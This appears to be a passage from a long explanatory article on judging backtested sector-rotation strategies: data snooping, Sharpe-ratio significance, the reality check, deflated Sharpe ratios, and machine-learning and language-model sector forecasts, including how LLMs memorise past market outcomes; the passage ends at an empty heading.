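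Whether the market or an equal split is the harder benchmark to beat also depends on the years tested. From 2020 to 2025 the S&P 500 earned 15.1% a year, compared with 13.3% for an equal split across the eleven sectors, rebalanced every year, but in other periods the equal split was harder to beat. In its review of a rotation rule based on past alphas, CXO Advisory argues that the average sector return is a fairer benchmark than the S&P 500 because the sectors on average did better than the index. It is safest to report both comparisons.

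### A checklist for published claims

- **Data:** Had someone published each figure, in the version used, before the simulated trade?
- **Sectors:** Did each sector exist at the time, with the companies that the study assigns to it?
- **Failures:** Does the test include companies and funds that later closed?
- **Timing:** How much of the gain remains if every trade happens one day or one week later?
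- **Dividends:** Do both the strategy and the benchmark include them, and does cash earn interest?
- **Training:** Did the researchers scale and tune the model on the training years only, and leave a gap before the test as long as the forecast period?
- **Years:** Does the rule still win without its best year, or if the test starts or ends a few years earlier?
- **Benchmark:** Could an investor with no forecast have bought the benchmark, and was it about as risky as the strategy?
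- **Attempts:** How many other rules did the researchers try?
- **Size:** Is the result plausible? A Sharpe ratio of 3 from forecasts of large shares or sectors is much more likely to come from a mistake than from skill.

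## How can skill be told apart from luck?

A backtest without any of the mistakes above can still show a profit by luck. Share returns vary so much from month to month that a worthless rule can do well for years, and a researcher who tries many rules will usually find one that did well.

### How long a track record has to be

A Sharpe ratio calculated from past returns is only an estimate of the rule's true ratio. Its standard error shows how far such estimates typically fall from the truth. In *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (2002), Lo derived formulas for this error. For an annual Sharpe ratio (SR) and independent returns that follow a bell curve, it is

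standard error ≈ √((1 + SR² ÷ (2 × number of returns per year)) ÷ years)

With monthly returns, the SR² term hardly matters, so the standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of years, which is still 0.32 after ten years. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* calculates a 95% range of 0.37 to 1.64 for the American market's Sharpe ratio from 2011 to 2020, a very good decade for shares.

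Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least two standard errors from zero. An advantage of 0.3 takes (2 ÷ 0.3)², or about 44, years to reach that threshold. For a rule judged against a benchmark, the calculation uses the information ratio, which is based on the return above the benchmark. The forecaster in the earlier example, who made one weak forecast a month and had an information ratio of 0.24, would need about 69 years.

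With a 44-year record, a rule with a true ratio of 0.3 has only a 50% chance of passing, because its estimated ratio will fall below 0.3 half the time. For an 80% chance, the record would have to cover about 90 years. Using daily returns instead of monthly ones barely helps. Daily returns give a better estimate of the standard deviation, but an investment's average return over a decade depends only on its value at the start and end.

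Lo also warns against the usual practice of multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to get a yearly one. This is correct only if each month's return is unrelated to the others. A correlation of 0.25 between neighbouring months makes the yearly standard deviation 21% larger than it would otherwise be, so the calculated yearly ratio is 21% too high.

### The best of many worthless rules

Data snooping means trying many rules on the same data and reporting the best, which makes luck look like skill. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best rule should look when none of them works. If a researcher tries N independent rules whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, then

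expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))) ÷ √years

where z(p) is the value that a bell-curve variable with a standard deviation of 1 stays below with probability p. For 100 rules, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 2.53. Over ten years, the expected best ratio is 2.53 ÷ 3.16, or 0.80. That is twice the ratio of 0.4 used earlier for the stock market as a whole, and a significance test that ignored the search would count it as strong evidence of skill.

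| Independent rules tried | Expected best ratio over 10 years | Over 37 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 0.63 |

A researcher can easily test 100 rules on sector indices. Timing each of eleven sectors with look-back periods of three, six and twelve months and holding periods of one, three and six months gives 11 × 3 × 3 = 99 rules. Testing each rule with and without the latest month doubles the number to 198.

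These rules are not independent, because a six-month and a twelve-month look-back often give the same signal. If the 99 rules are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, the expected best ratio over ten years is 0.60.

An experiment by Bailey and colleagues shows how much such overlap matters. They tested 8,800 trading rules, such as "buy on the eleventh trading day of each month and hold for four days", on an artificial share price that moved at random for 1,000 days. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. By the formula, 1.27 over four years is what to expect from the best of about 100 independent rules, far fewer than the 8,800 tested. One random series isn't enough to determine the exact number of independent rules, but most of the 8,800 differed from another by only a day or so.

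The number of rules tried is often unknown. Researchers forget the versions they dropped early, and they choose ideas that other people have already found to work on the same data. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that addresses part of this problem by logging every distinct strategy it evaluates, so the count does not depend on memory.

An investor who follows the luckiest of many worthless rules should expect to earn nothing from it before costs. Bailey and colleagues warn that a good backtest can even predict losses. In their simulations, though, this happened only when they forced a rule's good periods to cancel out its bad ones. When returns were purely random, the chosen rule's later performance averaged zero.

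### Testing the winner of a search

In 2000 the economist Halbert White published the "reality check", which tests whether the best of many rules is better than luck would produce. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, works with the rules' actual results and needs no estimate of how many of them are independent. The usual version has five steps:

1. For every rule and every date, subtract the benchmark's result from the rule's.
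2. Average these differences for each rule and note the largest average.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing short runs of consecutive dates at random, with repetition. All rules get the same dates, so similar rules still do well and badly together.
4. Average each rule's differences over the artificial history, subtract its average from step 2, and note the largest result. The subtraction removes any real skill, so what remains is luck.
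5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which luck did better than the actual best rule.

White applied the reality check to 3,654 models that forecast the next day's return on the S&P 500 from June 1991 to May 1994. Each model used three of 29 indicators based on past prices, such as recent momentum. The best model predicted the direction correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a benchmark based on the average past return. Tested as if it were the only model, it had a p-value of 0.0036, which looks like strong evidence of skill. The reality check gave a p-value of 0.204, so chance alone would produce a best model this good about one time in five.

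The test assumes that returns behave much the same way throughout the period. It also covers only the rules the researcher includes, so leaving out rules that failed makes the best rule look better.

Padding the list with bad rules has the opposite effect. The reality check assumes every rule is exactly as good as the benchmark, so hopeless rules add to the luck in step 4 and can keep the test from detecting a good one. Hansen showed this in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* (2003) and advised against using the reality check in its original form. In Hansen's improved version, the test of superior predictive ability (2005), rules that are clearly worse than the benchmark no longer raise the threshold that a good rule must pass.

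Hansen's test also divides each rule's average gain by its standard error. For example, over 120 months one rule might beat the benchmark by 0.30% a month with a standard deviation of 5%, and another by 0.25% with a standard deviation of 1%. The reality check uses the first rule because its gain is larger, although that gain is only 0.7 standard errors above zero, while Hansen's test uses the second, whose gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero and much better evidence of skill.

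Neither test estimates how good the winning rule really is. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) presents a method for calculating a range for the selected rule's true Sharpe ratio. The range accounts for the researcher having picked the rule because it had done best.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A reader of a published study rarely has the returns of all the rules that the researcher tried. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a measure that needs only the winner's returns, the number of trials and how widely the trials' Sharpe ratios were spread. It compares the winner with the expected best of N worthless rules instead of with zero:

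deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²))

Here SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, SR₀ is the expected best ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below x. Skewness is negative if the rule has occasional large losses, and kurtosis is high if extreme months are common. A bell curve has skewness 0 and kurtosis 3.

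Take the best of 100 rules over ten years of monthly returns, and suppose it had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0. Per month, SR is 1.0 ÷ √12, or 0.289, and SR₀ is 0.80 ÷ √12, or 0.231. With bell-curve returns the calculation is

Φ((0.289 − 0.231) × √119 ÷ 1.02) = Φ(0.62) = 73%

If the researcher had tried only this rule, SR₀ would be zero and the result would be 99.9%. If instead the rule's returns had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the result would drop from 73% to 70%. To reach 95%, the usual requirement, the winning rule would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.34.

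The 73% is not the probability that the rule works. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list confusing p-values with that probability among the five main errors in using Sharpe ratios. The measure is also stricter than it looks, because its formula gives SR₀ the full sampling error of a single rule, although the best of 100 rules varies much less. The best of 100 independent worthless rules would reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over ten years in only about 9% of searches, and 1.34 in about 0.2%.

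A strict test will almost never accept a strategy whose skill is real but modest. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has less than a 1% chance of showing 1.34 over ten years. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) argues that researchers should ask of any rule for accepting strategies whether it works and what is lost by using it.

Two recent studies illustrate the measure. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 rules for trading PepsiCo's shares against Coca-Cola's. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42%, so it did no better than the luckiest of 901 worthless rules would be expected to do. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had only 139 test days. With so many trials and so few days, the best strategy would be expected to reach a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26 by luck alone, or about 4 annualized,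 and none came close. Hardly any real strategy could have passed this test, so the result reflects the test's short length more than the quality of the strategies.

### Does the winner of one half win the other?

A researcher with the returns of every rule can also check whether the rule that does best on some dates tends to do well on the rest. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) put the returns in a table with one row per date and one column per rule, and cut the rows into 16 equal blocks of consecutive dates. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, they find the best rule in those eight and check how it ranks in the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices in which that rule ranks in the bottom half.

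If none of the rules works, this should happen about half the time. For the 8,800 monthly rules on random prices, the probability of overfitting was 55%. The researchers then added a real pattern to a second random series by raising returns in the first five trading days of each month by a quarter of their standard deviation. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much above the 1.27 that luck alone had produced, but the probability of overfitting was only 13%.

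The probability will be high even when every rule makes money if the rules are all about equally good, because the winner of one half will often rank low in the other. Like the reality check, the method needs the results of failed rules as well as successful ones, and it can't detect look-ahead bias or missing trading costs. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using it to search for a strategy, because a researcher who picks whichever set of rules gives the lowest probability is data snooping again.

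The 12,870 comparisons also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Two choices of eight blocks share four on average, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for neglecting this overlap. Many of the comparisons use later years to pick a rule and earlier years to test it, so the result shows whether rules perform consistently, not what an investor would have earned.

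### Higher thresholds and the replication debate

Data snooping also happens across a field, when hundreds of researchers test ideas on the same share prices and journals mostly publish the successes. In a 2016 paper, Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu counted more than 300 published factors that supposedly explain differences in share returns. They argued that a new factor's estimated effect should be at least three standard errors from zero, not two. Under that threshold, confirming a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 takes 100 years of data instead of 44.

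Harvey and Liu (2013) also proposed a way to calculate how much an investor should cut a reported Sharpe ratio. The simplest version multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. For 100 tests over ten years, a reported ratio of 0.9 shrinks to 0.24 (a 73% cut), while 1.5 shrinks only to 1.17 (22%). The common rule of thumb of halving every backtested ratio therefore cuts ordinary ratios too little and outstanding ones too much.

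Other researchers replied that most published findings hold up. In 2022 Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann recalculated 161 predictors of share returns that had been clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% were significant again. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen (2023) tested 153 factors in 93 countries and concluded that most can be replicated and work outside the original data.

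The two sides partly measure different things. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) explains the difference between the chance of making at least one false discovery and the share of discoveries that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 signals, of which 100 really work. At the usual threshold, about 80 of the real signals pass, along with about 22 of the 900 worthless ones. Some published findings are almost certainly false, but nearly four in five are true. If only ten of the 1,000 signals really work, about eight real ones and 25 worthless ones pass, so three quarters of the findings are false. The share of false findings therefore depends largely on how many of the tested ideas were good to begin with, which is hard to know because most failures go unpublished.

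The chance that a sector rule is false matters most to an investor who will follow only that rule. The replication results are only mildly reassuring about that, because they concern differences between thousands of individual shares, which researchers can check in dozens of countries. A rule that chooses among eleven American sectors makes far fewer independent bets, so luck can explain much more of its record. Reproducing a result on the same data also shows only that the original calculation was correct, not that the pattern will last.

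### Finding timing skill in a fund's returns

An outsider who knows a fund's monthly returns but not its forecasts can still look for timing skill. A good timer holds more shares before rises than before falls, and so gains a lot in strong months and loses relatively little in weak ones. In 1966 Jack Treynor and Kay Mazuy proposed fitting a curve to detect this:

fund's excess return = alpha + beta × m + gamma × m² + noise

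where m is the market's excess return. Skilled timing bends the curve upwards and makes gamma positive. Roy Henriksson and Robert Merton suggested two straight lines instead, in 1981:

fund's excess return = alpha + beta × m + gamma × max(0, −m) + noise

The last term is zero when the market beats bills and equals the market's shortfall when it doesn't. A timer might put everything in shares when expecting a rise and half in shares when expecting a fall. With perfect foresight, this timer earns 4% when the market gains 4% and loses 2% when it loses 4%, which gives a beta of 1 and a gamma of 0.5. A timer who is right 60% of the time, in rising and falling months alike, holds an average of 80% in shares before rises and 70% before falls, which gives a beta of 0.8 and a gamma of 0.1. Someone who guesses holds 75% on average in both cases and has a gamma of zero.

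For an index with the average return and volatility used earlier (0.53% and 4.6% a month), a gamma of 0.1 adds about 0.16% a month, or 1.9% a year, compared with always holding 80%. But that gamma would take around 65 years of monthly returns to reach two standard errors. If the timer had recorded each forecast, a test of direction like the one by Pesaran and Timmermann would need only about 100 months to detect a 60% hit rate, because it ignores the size of market moves.

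A positive gamma doesn't always mean skill. A fund that buys put options, contracts that pay out when prices fall, also loses less in bad months. It pays for this protection every month, which makes alpha negative, so a reader has to look at alpha and gamma together. The regressions can also fail to detect skill if the fund moves in and out of shares within the month.

To judge someone who times a single sector, the researcher replaces the market's return with that sector's. Sector rotation is harder to test this way because it requires a separate gamma for each sector's return relative to the market, and a few decades of data are not enough to estimate eleven gammas well.

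### How walk-forward tests wear out

A walk-forward test, like the one Massaad and colleagues ran on industry trends, simulates an investor who picks new settings every year from the latest five years of data. The results from the test years form one out-of-sample record. Because the rule changes over time, this record evaluates the method of choosing rules, not any particular rule.

A test record is out-of-sample only the first time it is used. A researcher who dislikes the result may switch to a seven-year window, drop a sector or add a volatility filter, and run the test again. Each change responds to results from the test years, so those years influence the choice of method, as training data do. If a researcher tries 20 independent versions and all are worthless, the best would still be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.6 over ten years. The deflated Sharpe ratio can correct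 for this only if the researcher counts every run.

Even a single run can be biased by hindsight. Anyone who designs a rule in 2026 knows that technology shares soared and that banks collapsed in 2008, and may favour ideas that fit those events. Bailey and colleagues raise this objection to all tests on past data that researchers set aside. They also cite advice not to set data aside when there are fewer than 1,000 observations. A thousand monthly returns would span 83 years, more than twice the life of the S&P 500 sector indices.

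A walk-forward test also follows just one path through history, so a single crisis can determine the result. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes an alternative that recombines blocks of data into several paths. With six blocks, two of them used for testing each time, there are 15 ways to split the data, and the test results combine into five complete histories. If a rule does well in one of the five and badly in the others, its success was probably luck. However, the model often trains on years that come after the test years, which no investor could have done.

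### Forecasts recorded in advance

Only data that don't exist yet are certain to be free of snooping. Bailey and colleagues describe how two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results over the following six months, whatever happened. A useful record, made in advance, states the index, period, benchmark and trading costs for every forecast, and the date on which the forecaster will add up the results. Such a record rules out look-ahead bias and tuning on the test data. This is especially valuable for language models, because their training data may include the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

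Recording forecasts doesn't prevent selection if the forecaster can hide some of them. White and Bailey et al. both describe a scam that does this. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the swindler writes only to those who got the correct forecast, again splitting them in two. After ten weeks, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh. An honest fund company can produce a similar effect by starting ten small funds and advertising only the best. Even if none of the managers has skill, the best of the ten funds should have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 after three years.

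Unlike a list of forecasts, a record of trading with real money shows that the investor could buy at the assumed prices, and it includes all the costs. But luck affects real returns as much as simulated ones, so a live record does not confirm skill any faster. Someone who correctly predicts 55% of the time whether a sector will beat the market needs about 400 forecasts for that record to be two standard errors above the 50% expected from chance. At one forecast a month, that takes 33 years. Forecasting all eleven sectors every month would cut it to three years if the forecasts were independent. If each month's eleven forecasts are worth only 1.6 independent ones, as in the earlier example, it still takes about 21 years.

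A live record can expose an exaggerated backtest much sooner. If a seller advertises a Sharpe ratio of 2 but the rule earns no more than Treasury bills in its first two years of trading, the result is 2.8 standard errors below the claim.

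## Do machine learning and language models forecast sectors better?

Machine learning methods let the data determine the form of a pattern, whereas an ordinary regression assumes a straight line. The LASSO is one of the simplest. Neural networks and decision trees can also find effects that depend on a combination of conditions, for example that rising interest rates hurt real-estate shares mainly when property companies have a lot of debt. But a more flexible model also fits more chance patterns, and a monthly history of sector returns has only a few hundred data points.

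The evidence so far is mixed. In the longest sector test, portfolios based on machine-learning forecasts beat an equal split across industries for decades, but the forecasts were hardly more accurate than the LASSO's. The sector tests of language models cover only a few months, and the models' training data covers some of those months.

### Ten models for 60 industries

In *Online Ensemble of Models for Optimal Predictive Performance*, Miao and Polak (2023) sorted about 9,000 American companies into 60 industries. They collected 94 characteristics of each company that earlier researchers had linked to returns, such as recent momentum. For each industry, they combined the companies' values for each characteristic into one number, weighted to capture as much of the variation as possible. Ten models, including the LASSO, decision trees and neural networks with six to twelve layers, used an industry's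 94 numbers to forecast its return in the next month.

Different models did best in different industries, so Miao and Polak combined them. Within each industry, every model starts with the same weight, and each month

new weight = old weight × (1 + learning rate × gain)

The gain is positive if the model's latest squared error was smaller than a typical squared return. A model also gains if it forecasts well while disagreeing with the models that already have large weights. If the learning rate is 0.1 and one model has a gain of 0.5 every month while another has −0.5, the better model has 77% of their combined weight after a year.

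Miao and Polak retrained the models every year on about 30 years of earlier data and tested them from 1987 to 2021. The table shows the returns with companies in each industry weighted by market value.

| Portfolio | Return per year |
|---|---|
| Five industries with the highest forecasts | 13.9% |
| The same, after costs of 0.15% per dollar traded | 12.6% |
| Equal split across all industries | 10.9% |
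| Five industries with the lowest forecasts | 9.5% |
| S&P 500, as reported | 8.9% |
| S&P 500 with dividends | about 11.3% |

The reported S&P 500 return of 8.9% a year leaves out dividends, since the index itself rose at that rate, from 242 to 4,766 over those 35 years. With dividends included, the advantage of the top five industries over the index falls from 5.0 percentage points a year to about 2.5 before costs.

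The cost figures imply that the strategy traded about seven and a half times the portfolio's value each year. Trading costs of about 0.35% would therefore have erased its advantage over the equal split, and costs of about 0.30% would have erased its advantage over the S&P 500 with dividends. Institutions commonly pay 0.15% to 0.30% to trade shares, so an investor would have kept at most slightly more than half of the advantage.

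The forecasts are less impressive than the portfolio. Miao and Polak report an average out-of-sample R² of 1.12% a month, but they measure it against a forecast of zero instead of the historical average. Suppose an industry earns 0.7% a month above Treasury bills on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5%. Someone who forecast 0.7% every month would have an R² of about 1.1% on this measure without any skill at timing. The combination also barely improved on the LASSO alone, which had an R² of 1.11%, and a plain average of the ten models, which had 1.07%.

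A constant forecast can't rank industries, so the gap between the top and bottom groups is better evidence of skill. After adjustment for the market, company size, value and momentum, the top five industries had an alpha of 0.35% a month, 2.2 standard errors from zero. That passes the usual test but not the stricter threshold of three standard errors that Harvey and co-authors proposed. The strategy did especially well during the pandemic, but without 2020 and 2021 it would still have beaten the equal split by about 2.5 percentage points a year, instead of 2.9.

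Miao and Polak left out ordinary regression and the smaller neural networks because these had forecast poorly, mostly with negative out-of-sample R² values. An investor in 1987 could not have known which models would forecast poorly. The effect of leaving them out may be small, since the method is designed to give poor models less weight anyway.

### Sector funds and changing market conditions

Karatas and Hirsa (2021), in *Two-Stage Sector Rotation Methodology Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques*, used neural networks to forecast the prices of eight sector exchange-traded funds (ETFs) between 2000 and 2019 from economic data such as output and unemployment. They held the four sectors with the highest forecast returns and report that this beat an equal split across sectors, even when they forecast over long horizons.

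Karatas and Hirsa's data preparation probably improved their results. Many of the economic figures appear only quarterly or yearly, so they filled in the missing months by drawing a straight line between the published values. Suppose output is 100 in March and 94 in June. The line puts April at 98 and May at 96, so the data for a trade at the end of April already include a slump that statisticians would not report until late July. They also compared several kinds of network and chose the one whose portfolios had the best returns, so some of the winning network's record is due to luck.

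Later studies tried to adapt their models to market conditions. In *RegimeFolio*, Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2025) sorted days into calm, moderate and turbulent using the VIX, an index of the volatility option traders expect. They trained separate decision-tree models for each sector and each kind of day, and used the forecasts to trade shares in 34 large American companies from seven sectors. They report a gain of 137.0% from 2020 to 2024 after costs of 0.1% per trade, compared with 73.8% for the S&P 500.

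Both totals misstate what an investor would have earned because they add the returns on the three kinds of day, which were 45.2%, 52.8% and 39.0% for the strategy and 38.7%, 41.3% and −6.2% for the index. Returns from different periods compound, and compounding these gives 208% for the strategy and 84% for the index. The index actually gained 82% over those years without dividends and about 97% with them.

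The corrected figures would make the strategy look even better, but they are mostly not out-of-sample. According to the paper, the researchers trained the models on data from 2020 to 2023, which left only 2024 for testing. They also compared three ways of splitting days by the VIX over all five years, which gave Sharpe ratios of 0.94, 1.06 and 1.17, and used the best one for the headline result.

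### What 65 months can show

Supriadi (2026), in *Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation*, ran a cleaner test on all eleven S&P 500 sector ETFs, from August 2020 to December 2025. Each month, a statistical model uses the VIX and the latest market return to estimate whether shares are in a good or a bad phase. It switches phase only when the estimated probability of the new phase is at least 65%. The method favours sectors with high recent returns and small losses in good phases, and holds the mix with the smallest past losses in bad ones.

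| Portfolio | Return per year | Sharpe ratio | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 16.4% | 0.86 | 23.9% |
| Equal split across sectors | 14.3% | 0.78 | 18.3% |
| Supriadi's method | 13.4% | 0.63 | 14.2% |
| Lowest-variance mix | 10.6% | 0.61 | 13.5% |
| Older version without phases | 10.7% | 0.58 | 14.5% |

Supriadi emphasises the gain of 2.8 points a year over the older version. But holding the index or an equal split would have earned more, with a higher Sharpe ratio and without trading 30% of the portfolio each month. Trading costs of 0.20% would have reduced the method's return to 12.6%. Its advantage was that its largest loss, in the 2022 downturn, was smaller. The lowest-variance mix did slightly better on that measure without forecasting good and bad phases.

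Sixty-five months is too short a period to tell whether the method is better or worse than the index. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over that time is about 0.43, so the method's true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.5.

The model's phase classification changed only four times in the whole period. Supriadi tried nine combinations of settings, and six gave identical results. The other three produced six changes, and the two extra changes lowered the return from 13.4% to 11.5% a year.

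Supriadi also applied the tests for luck from the previous section. The probability of backtest overfitting was 85%, but Supriadi gives this little weight because most of the settings produced the same portfolio. The reported deflated Sharpe ratio was 99.8%, above the usual requirement of 95%. However, the published values fit a calculation that combines yearly Sharpe ratios with a count of months. Using monthly ratios and the same allowance for the number of trials gives roughly 80%.

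### Forecasting models trained on other kinds of data

In a newer approach borrowed from language models, developers train one large model on huge collections of time series, such as electricity use, traffic and sales, and then apply it to series outside that training data. If general patterns such as trends and cycles carry over to shares, a forecaster could avoid the problem of short financial histories.

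Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested this idea on daily returns of individual shares, using data from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. They tested models such as Chronos and TimesFM as released, after fine-tuning (further training) on financial data, and with the same design trained from scratch on financial data alone. They compared these with CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. The portfolios, updated daily, bought the American shares with the highest forecasts and sold short those with the lowest. The table shows results before trading costs for models given the previous 512 days of data.

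| Model | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos as released | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos after fine-tuning | about zero | 0.07 at most |
| Chronos trained from scratch on financial data | 36.8% | 5.42 |

Fine-tuning made the trading results worse. With only five days of history, it improved the model's R² from −47% to −17%, but the portfolio still made almost nothing. A likely reason is that daily returns are nearly all noise, so a model can reduce its average error by forecasting almost the same small number for every share. This loses the ranking of shares, which is all the portfolio uses.

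Training on more financial data helped. A version of TimesFM trained on returns from around the world and on company characteristics reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, higher than CatBoost's. The models' failure to transfer therefore seems to come from their original training data rather than their design. Trading costs still removed much of the profit. At a cost of 0.20%, some Sharpe ratios in the cost tables remained positive, but at 0.40% all were negative.

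These results are weak evidence for sector timing, because the Sharpe ratios come from spreading tiny advantages across many shares. CatBoost predicted the direction of a share's return correctly only about 51% of the time, which corresponds to an information coefficient of 0.02. At that level of skill, Grinold's formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 6.4 with about 400 independent bets a day. If eleven sectors provide only 1.6 independent bets a day, the ratio falls to 0.4 before trading costs, and the costs of frequent switching would remove much of that.

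### Language models as sector investors

Language models can use information that numerical models can't, such as news articles and the minutes of central bank meetings. Quek, Vittori and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Top-Down Sector Allocation in Automated Trading*, built a system that works through the decision in the order a fund manager might:

1. One language model reads news articles, 300,000 in all, and notes whether they are good or bad for particular companies.
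2. The system calculates monthly changes in inflation, employment and business activity, and summarises the Federal Reserve's minutes.
3. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the company Meta, judges the state of the economy and decides how much to put in each of the eleven sectors.
4. The same model picks shares within each sector to buy or sell short.

The simulated investor started with $100 million and paid 0.10% commission plus 0.10% for price impact on each trade. The system gained 8.79% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.51. A version without the sector step, which put 1% of the portfolio in each trade, lost 1.39% with a Sharpe ratio of −0.61. Quek and colleagues call this version a momentum strategy, but they describe it as ranking shares by news and economic data, so beating it does not show that the system beats a momentum rule.

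The test covered only January to June 2019, because of the cost of computing. Over half a year, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so the system's 2.51 is less than two standard errors from zero. The S&P 500 returned 18.5% with dividends in those six months, more than twice the system's return. The system sold shares short, so it may have taken less market risk, but the index's Sharpe ratio was also about 2.5 if its volatility was about 13% a year.

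Voronina, Romanko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-enhanced Sector-based Investment Portfolio Construction*, compared twelve language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. For each S&P 500 sector, they asked each model to pick 20 shares that might beat the sector index, and then to suggest weights. The models did not choose between sectors, so the study tests their ability to pick shares, not to time moves between sectors.

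From January to March 2025, many of the portfolios beat their sector indices. Fewer did from April to June, when the market crashed over American tariffs and then recovered. In both quarters, the portfolios did well in energy, financials and technology and badly in consumer staples. No model was consistently best.

Two features of the test made success easier. For each model and sector, Voronina and colleagues formed five portfolios from the shares the model chose, using the model's own weights, equal weights or one of three optimization methods. They counted the choice of shares as good if any of the five beat the index. They also used adjusted share prices from Yahoo Finance, which include dividends, while the sector indices on that site are price indices, which exclude them. In a sector with a dividend yield of 3%, this would give the portfolios an advantage of about 0.7% a quarter.

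In some sectors the models had few companies to choose from. The energy index contains 23, so a portfolio of 20 holds nearly the whole sector with different weights. Yet one model suggested 84 energy shares over its ten attempts. The researchers removed the 64 that were not in the index before forming the portfolios.

The models were also not tested live over the two quarters. Nine of the twelve came out after January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, after both quarters had ended. Training data for most of the models stopped before the test began, but Voronina and colleagues acknowledge that the Claude 4 models' data ran into early 2025.

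### How a model can remember the answer

A language model's training data end at a date called its knowledge cutoff. The data include many articles about what markets did before then, so a model that seems to forecast the past may be reproducing what those articles reported. Quek and colleagues gave their system only news and figures that had already come out on each simulated day. But Llama-3.3-70B has a cutoff of December 2023, almost five years after the test began, so its training data could include later news from the test period. Programs that check the input data for later prices, like those in *FINCOSMOS*, can't detect information stored inside the model.

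Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) showed in *The Memorization Problem* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had memorized economic data from before its October 2023 cutoff. Given only a date, it could produce the exact closing level of the S&P 500 on certain days, and unemployment rates accurate to a tenth of a point.

Researchers often try to solve the problem by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the quarters between then and its training cutoff. For quarters after the training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. Few such quarters had passed, so the 40% is imprecise, but the drop is too large to be chance.

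Removing names and dates does not reliably help either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a call between managers and investors of the furniture maker Ethan Allen, with the company, numbers, places and dates blanked out. It correctly named the company, quarter and year. For Apple's calls, it identified the company every time, and the quarter and year 93.2% of the time. An unnamed sector in an unnamed month could be just as easy to recognise if the description mentions a market that fell by a third in five weeks.

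They argue more generally that no test on years before the cutoff can separate skill from memory. If a model predicts that bank shares will fall in 2008, the prediction could come from either. A poor forecast doesn't rule out memory, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may rate a cheerful 2007 article on housing as bad news, and the researcher would mistake this for insight. Tasks whose answers later events can't change, such as listing the companies an article mentions, are mostly safe.

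### Measuring the effect of memory

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to measure how much a particular forecast owes to memory. They give the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each possible one, so the researchers can calculate

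recall = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 99.99% for 29 July 2020, when Kodak's shares rose as much as 318% after news of a government loan. The model's average recall was clearly above zero throughout the years covered by its training data and dropped almost to zero immediately afterwards.

Gao and colleagues then asked the model to judge news headlines. Each step up in its judgement, say from neutral to positive, was followed by a 0.21% higher return the next day. The effect was about a third stronger when recall was one standard deviation above average. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall made no difference. This suggests that memory explains only part of the apparent skill. The same model chose sectors in the 2019 test by Quek and colleagues, so its results there probably benefited from memory too, though nobody has measured by how much.

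### Models that have never seen the future

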